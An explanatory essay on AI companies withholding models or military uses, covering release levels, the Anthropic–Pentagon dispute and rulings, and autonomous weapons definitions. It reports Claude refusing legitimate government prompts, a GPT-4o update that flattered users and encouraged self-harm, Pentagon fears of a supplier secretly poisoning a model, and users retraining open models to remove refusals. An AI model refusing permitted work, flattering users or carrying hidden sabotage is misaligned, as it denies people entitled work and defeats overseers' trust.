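# Whether AI companies should withhold capable models, or autonomous weapons work, from governments and the public

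## What companies can withhold, and from whom

Companies that develop artificial intelligence decide who may use their models and for what. In February 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publicly refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense (called the Department of War in official documents since September 2025) had asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In April, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project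 Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and to the fact that the company could not yet block its most dangerous outputs.

So one customer could use a model for nearly everything except two purposes, while the public could not use the other model at all. Both cases concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Whether a company should impose either restriction depends a good deal on what it withholds and from whom.

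### What a company can hold back

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that it learned in training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model. OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads from a single site at more than three million a month.

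Most customers use AI models by sending requests to a server, without access to the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, likens this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. AI software is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use remotely, he argues, so a company can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute. When Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT, they left out the code that produces text because they worried about offensive output. No version of the file could allow only the good uses. Users couldn't generate any text without the missing code, but once they found a replacement online, they could use the model without restriction.

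A company can also give access but forbid particular uses, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. It can decline to do custom engineering as well. It could, for example, sell an army its standard model but decline to adapt it to a weapon. This matters because a standard product often does not fit a government's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable there. The military had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to fit AI into its operations.

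Companies can also withhold information about the model itself. At the far end of the scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) are systems whose existence is known only to a select group inside the developer. Anthropic, by contrast, published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview's capabilities and risks, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It withheld details of many of the software flaws the model had found, but published cryptographic hashes of them, which are short codes computed from the withheld text. These would let outsiders check later that the company had possessed the details, without revealing them before a repair was ready.

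### Safeguards and usage restrictions

People often speak of a company's "limits" on a model without separating two kinds that work, and fail, quite differently.

Safeguards are technical measures, such as training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. They let a company release a model while withholding some of its capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic offered the same underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with filters that redirect certain requests, such as those about breaking into a computer network, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic reported that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions and acknowledged that some of the requests they caught were harmless.

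A usage restriction is a contract term or policy that the software need not enforce. The court called Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the military's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not access the scores and the monitor could not stop anything.

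Publishing a model's weights affects the two kinds of limit differently. Users can switch off a filter that comes with a downloaded model, and they can retrain the model until it stops refusing; Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have altered for this purpose. A licence still applies, but the company has little idea who is breaking it. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military applications, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that the models went to military use anyway. Meta had no way to cut off a user who already had the file, though these allegations don't show how often such licences fail.

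### The range of release

Solaiman set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For frontier models in 2026, the important steps are internal-only use, restricted release, paid public access and open weights, and a company gives up some control at each.

An internal-only model is a finished or nearly finished model that a company uses but doesn't offer to customers. The company can log every use, change the model whenever it likes, and has nothing to recall. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. But withholding a model from customers doesn't guarantee control over it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that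 "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and she traces some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Under restricted release, a company keeps the weights and gives access to selected organisations, which it can later cut off. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October, security teams could apply for one of three tiers of access. A developer cannot be sure who is using its model, however, because, as Solaiman points out, users can share a password or a screen with people the developer never approved.

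A company that sells public access to a model no longer chooses its customers, but it keeps most of its other controls. In November 2026, anyone with a suitable subscription could use Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic stored traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though for the time being some business customers could opt out. It could also adjust the filters after launch, as it had for Fable 5, whose biology filters had blocked too many innocent questions. Companies can also withdraw a model or an update. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched both off for every customer the same day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend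 access*, 2026). A notice reproduced by Willison (2026) promised to begin restoring access on 1 July.

All this requires access to the running model, which the company does not have on the Pentagon's systems. The court found that once Anthropic supplies a model to the department or to a contractor, it cannot access the model, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. For the supplier, this is closer to giving the weights away than to selling a subscription, except that the copy stays inside government systems. Any bargaining power a company has over military use is therefore greatest before delivery.

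When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it loses almost all ability to monitor how the model is used. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a repair but cannot make anyone install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release. Their framework does not oppose openness. It counts outside scrutiny, cheaper research and local control of data among the benefits, and one of its two sponsors, Z.AI, is a Chinese developer that publishes models itself. It also notes that the largest models need so much computing power that the risk of deliberate misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

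Some developers have released models in stages because a release can't be reversed. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms as it went. Stability AI planned a similar staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with hosted access, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A company can hold a model at one stage only while it keeps the weights secure. Irreversibility is a reason to hesitate before publishing weights, but it is little help in deciding how long to wait, because waiting also keeps the model from people who could have used it well.

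### Who goes without

The government is rarely a single customer, so a company can refuse to supply soldiers and still supply other parts of it. While Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon, it was briefing senior officials at several other agencies about Mythos, before anyone outside the company had access. According to news reports that the court cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, started using it in April. An August 2025 agreement had offered Claude to all three branches of government.

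Some restrictions target foreign states or their nationals. Some of Fable 5's filters are designed to detect attempts at distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another, because Anthropic had found large-scale attempts to build rival models this way in authoritarian countries. The June order restricted access by nationality, even for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The decision to withhold was not Anthropic's, and the company openly disagreed with it while carrying it out.

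A company's control over who uses its model depends on how it releases the model. With restricted release, it can accept a bank as a customer and refuse an army. Once it publishes the weights, any army can obtain and use them, even if the licence forbids military use. A company that publishes its best weights therefore cannot rely on a contract to keep them out of military use.

### Why the two debates meet

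Anthropic's refusal and its secrecy both raise a worry about concentrated control, where very few people, in a company or a government, command the strongest AI. They otherwise look like separate subjects, one about war and the other about product safety.

The worry about concentrated power is an argument both for refusing the state and against keeping models private. In a January 2026 essay quoted by the court, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, even within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Solaiman sees the central tension in any release decision as one between openness, which shares power, and closedness, which limits harm. She observes that even a company that gives selected users access still makes the critical decisions itself. Tse and colleagues list the spread of power beyond a few countries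 and laboratories among the main benefits of open weights.

Someone who fears concentrated control above all could consistently applaud Anthropic in February and object in April. A government commands police and soldiers, so one might reasonably fear the same model more in its hands than in a company's. But voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, which is roughly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Fear of concentrated control does not settle either case unless one also says whose control is worse and what else would restrain it.

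Someone other than the company could decide who gets access. Shevlane argues that controlled access need not give power to technology firms, since governments could regulate access decisions or other bodies could make them, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators run the tiers. Outside control addresses the complaint about private secrecy better than the fear of the state, because the regulator usually belongs to the same government whose uses of AI the refusal was meant to check. Publishing the weights would prevent both companies and regulators from controlling access, but it would also make the model's dangerous capabilities available to anyone who can afford to run it.

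The cases below differ in what was unavailable and to whom. In two of them, the June order and Meta's licence, the company either did not choose to withhold access or could not enforce its choice.

| Case | Held back | From whom | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Weights of the larger versions, for up to nine months | The public | Smaller versions |
| Meta's open-weight models | Permission for military use, by licence only | Military users | The weights, to anyone |
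| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025–26 | Permission for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | The US military | Claude for most other military work, on Anthropic's offer |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Weights and general access | The public | Access for about 50 organisations; a long public description |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Access, by government order | Foreign nationals under the order; all customers in practice | Anthropic's other models |
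| Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026 | Weights, access and much of the information | Outside customers | Some results, such as mathematical proofs |

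## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for about two years they praised the model and accepted Anthropic's limits on its use. Anthropic later sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which published a detailed account by Judge Rita Lin of how this arrangement ended. She relied mostly on facts that neither side disputed, including three months of emails between the company and the Pentagon.

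### From contract to ultimatum

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those prohibitions were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company its two-year agreement in July 2025.

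The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic conceded everything except the two prohibitions. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

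On 9 January 2026, Hegseth turned the Pentagon's negotiating position into policy. His memorandum on AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services, so any concession to Anthropic would now be an exception to a department-wide rule. The requirement appeared under a heading calling for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay critical of Hegseth, quotes a further demand for models "free from usage policy constraints".

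Amodei's argument in the emails was largely technical. On 15 January he told Michael that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He thought Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results alone might not have ended the disagreement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

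Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He did not suggest that the model was unsafe or insecure, according to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

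On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to provide the access Hegseth wanted, saying Anthropic could not do so "in good conscience". He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The same day, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department officials told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". OpenAI announced its own deal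 with the Pentagon within hours.

Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

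### What a government can do to a supplier that refuses

Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, observes that the Pentagon "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". But switching suppliers might still leave Claude inside products that other contractors sell to the military, and the Pentagon gave this as a reason for going further. Judge Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to offer ways to deal with a risky subcontractor.

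Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but he never did. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes. The older, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a company from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command forces. Lawfare traces it to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks through malware on a USB drive. Congress defined the risk as the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." such a system. The secretary need not warn the supplier first, but he must decide in writing that no less intrusive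 measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which measures he considered. This statute gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or defence contractors' unrelated business.

Hegseth also used 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency bar a company from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. The law covers risks from "any person", and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The agency must normally notify the supplier and hear its response before deciding, but it can postpone these steps when national security is urgently at stake. This law too requires the agency to find that no less intrusive measure would be enough.

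Lin considered the threats of 24 February inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. If the danger is sabotage, she is surely right, because it would make little sense to force a suspected saboteur to supply the military. The threats are more consistent if the danger is dependence, since a military may find a model indispensable and therefore regard the supplier's power to restrict it as a risk. This was the Pentagon's strongest argument, but it needed a statute that covers a supplier who says openly what it will not allow.

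### Two cases in two courts

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review exclusions under section 4713. Lin heard the other challenges, which were to the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252.

The first court rulings differed. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked all three measures. In her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), she wrote that the government had never before applied the supply-chain label to a domestic company. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's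 case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported at the time that, under the two rulings, defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon, and other agencies could keep buying it.

The final rulings split the same way as the earlier ones. Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

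| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | President's order, Hegseth's announcement, section 3252 designation | Section 4713 exclusion |
| Definition of the risk | Covert, hostile acts | What a supplier does, whatever its motive |
| Evidence | No sign that Anthropic would sabotage a model | "Ample support" for a national security risk |
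| Speech | Retaliation for public criticism | Exclusion for refusing a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Deference | Some, if the record supports the government's reasons | More, because the case involves national security |

### Whether open refusal is a supply-chain risk

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed. She read the statute as describing hacks and other covert acts, and cited a 2010 Senate report in which the drafters worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that if stubborn bargaining were enough to make a vendor a potential adversary, the limits Congress put on the secretary's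 power would mean nothing.

Anthropic argued that section 4713 also concerns hostile states and other bad actors. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected this after examining each of the section's verbs. The trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, sets out the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On the majority's reading, to "manipulate" is to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow it. A company that builds restrictions into a model controls how it works and can prevent the military from using some of its functions. Neither verb requires secrecy or a bad motive, so the court looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

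Henderson devoted her whole dissent to this point. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the majority had turned the risk into a certainty for any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable. She had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department" at the hearing in May, Courthouse News reported.

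The wording partly supports each side. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so readers would normally take it to mean other acts of the same kind, which favours Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where the earlier law has "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats.

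Henderson's warning about the consequences is harder to answer. Commercial software usually comes with terms of use, and under the majority's reading, a supplier cannot defend itself by showing that it was open about them. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but this requirement protects suppliers only if judges examine the finding closely. The two courts' statutory rulings could still both be correct, because the laws are worded differently. The courts disagree more directly about the facts.

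### What the Pentagon feared Anthropic would do

Michael's memorandum said that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. On 17 March he told Lin's court that this was "reasonably likely". Anthropic answered with evidence that it had no way to do this, and Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that the department worried Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version before delivering it, and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

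The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted it. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it. As far as the government told Lin, the Pentagon's audit of the versions it already had found no wrongdoing.

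The distrust arose from two incidents. In one, Claude refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even carelessness. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic took no step to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

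The D.C. Circuit gave such events more weight. It found that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". It also described a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. A commander has reason to worry about that uncertainty even if the supplier means well. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

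The majority conflates the restrictions that made Claude refuse tasks with the terms that Anthropic would not give up. The restrictions came from Claude's training and filters, while the terms were only promises in a contract. An "any lawful use" clause would have ended those promises, but it would not by itself have retrained the model. The refusals are therefore a better reason to doubt that a model trained this way suits a military than to exclude a company over a clause.

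Katsas and Rao did express broader doubts about the model at the May hearing. Katsas said there was "still this concern that the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded that the same is true of models from the Pentagon's other AI suppliers. Anthropic differed from those suppliers in the terms it set and in how loyal the Pentagon considered it.

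Lin also doubted that the stated reasons were the real ones. Michael's memorandum was ready one business day after Hegseth announced the decision it was supposed to justify. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He explained that a reorganisation in 2025 had given his office the job. Hegseth wrote to Congress that no milder measure was available, but did not discuss any. The government's lawyers later cited a leaked memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about their deal, but the memo did not become public until the day after the designation.

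How much these weaknesses matter depends on how much a court should defer to the government. Lin gave the government's predictions some weight but required a reason that the record could support. The D.C. Circuit majority held that national security assessments call for more deference. Section 4713 requires only a risk, so a secretary can act before any model has been sabotaged. Still, the government never showed that Anthropic had interfered with a model in military use or planned to, and it based its case for exclusion on what the company might do.

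### Punishing speech or refusing a bad bargain

Anthropic also claimed that the government had punished it for speaking out, which the First Amendment forbids. To succeed before Lin, it had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

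The documents gave Lin unusually direct evidence of motive. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute became public, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, although the company's restrictions were already two years old.

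The government replied that Amodei had argued publicly for AI safety for years without any penalty, and that the measures came only after Anthropic refused the clause. It also argued that Michael would not have kept negotiating if the aim had been to silence the company. Lin answered that the government was seeking a deal in private while making an example of Anthropic in public. She also noted that, by the government's own later account, the danger of secret tampering would have remained even if Anthropic had signed. When she asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

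The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's explanation that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the courts were reviewing different measures. The Pentagon's objection to a contract term can explain why it stopped using Claude and told its contractors to stop using it in their military work. It does not explain why Trump's ban covered every agency, including, as Lin had pointed out in March, the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer have used Claude to design a website. Nor does it explain the order that defence contractors stop all business with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers admitted had no legal basis. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for these broader measures. Michael's complaints about the press suggest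 retaliation in the narrower exclusion too, but the Pentagon's objection to the contract term is a plausible reason on its own.

### Notice before or after

The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually requires the government to warn someone and hear them out before taking away something they have a right to. Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract, but Lin found that the government had damaged its reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Together, these losses entitled it to advance notice unless there was an emergency. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August, which also required notice for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

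Advance notice might have made a difference in Anthropic's case. Michael's main fear was that the company could interfere with a model while it was running, and Anthropic could have told him that it couldn't. But Anthropic did not see the documents behind the designation until after it had sued.

Section 4713 allows the secretary to act before hearing from the supplier if the need is urgent, and Hegseth did so. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied because the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic what it had done and why, and then gave it a fair chance to object. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon considered the company's objections and reaffirmed the exclusion on 3 June, and that Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution. The claim of urgency looks weak because the Pentagon allowed Claude to stay on its systems for up to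 six months. The department could reply that it needed time to replace a tool its forces were using, but it could easily have given the company a week's notice within that period.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required. The petition also cites the conflict with Lin's decision. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take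 the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August, Lin replaced that temporary order with a permanent one and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. Together, the two decisions keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts but allow other agencies, and defence contractors in their civilian business, to use it.

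Neither court held that Anthropic had to supply Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. They disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that refuses can lose all its Pentagon work, including work through other contractors, and the secretary need not show any ill intent. Lin's ruling bars the government from punishing criticism by adding a ban across all agencies or a boycott by private firms.

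Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions before Lin issued her injunction. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but by then the injunction was in force. A smaller company, or one more dependent on military customers, might not have been able to refuse and wait for a court.

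The judges did not have to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control weapons or whether existing law permits the kind of surveillance Anthropic feared. They also did not settle who should set limits on these uses. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, argued that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the President and the people. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows those officials to reject a supplier that disagrees with them. Neither court had to decide whether officials could also force a supplier to cooperate, because Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act.

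## Whether AI models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in lethal autonomous weapons largely because it did not think the model was reliable enough. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected that today's frontier models are too unreliable to run them. Evidence can support or undermine that claim, but it matters which weapons he meant.

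### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. A weapon that an operator watches and can stop still counts as autonomous, and the directive calls it operator-supervised.

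A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can track and rank these targets, time the shot and steer itself towards them. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Other governments use similarly imprecise terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate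 human oversight" as the British standard and "meaningful human control" as the one that 42 states favour.

Even officials describe the rule loosely. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in department policy. The 2023 version still allows weapons that operate unsupervised once activated, if senior officials approve them.

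In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, similarly defined autonomous weapons in its 2021 position as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, its sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general target profile, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This definition includes some mines, which the Pentagon's directive excludes. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those designed to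 attack people.

### Four cases near the line

A warship's automatic missile defence is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. Once a sailor switches it on, it selects and shoots at whatever its sensors class as an incoming missile. The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, but it exempts this kind because an operator supervises it, it fires at objects and it defends a crewed ship. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars by itself, dates from the early 1990s. Militaries have accepted autonomy for decades where a sensor can recognise the target by a simple signal. None of these weapons needed a language model, and Anthropic's argument does not count against them.

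A drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link is usually semi-autonomous. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight, recognise targets and detonate without a signal. A drone that lost its signal and then searched for a different aircraft of the same type would be an autonomous weapon. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a drone is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator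 still decides whether they attack.

Suppose that a language model ranks targets and an officer approves one every few seconds. Under the directive, this is semi-autonomous at most, because software may suggest and prioritise targets as long as the operator controls the selection. If the model is part of a planning system rather than a weapon, the directive may not apply at all. But in a few seconds an officer can check little more than whether an entry looks plausible. In November, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported an agreement between Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping, but it would not obviously rule out this arrangement.

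This case is the closest to what Claude has done. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many officers may have been working at once. Early in the war, US forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. NOTUS does not attribute that error to a model, but the error shows how a target list can contain a mistake that a quick human check misses.

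The last case is a spoken order to a drone swarm. A commander says "destroy the tanks by the bridge", a language model turns the words into instructions, and other software flies the drones. If the commander means a particular formation, he has selected a specific target group. If he says "destroy any tanks in the valley", the swarm selects the targets and the weapon is autonomous, although the model and the drones are the same. Just Security describes a less clear case, in which a brigade sends a swarm after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may find and attack them one by one.

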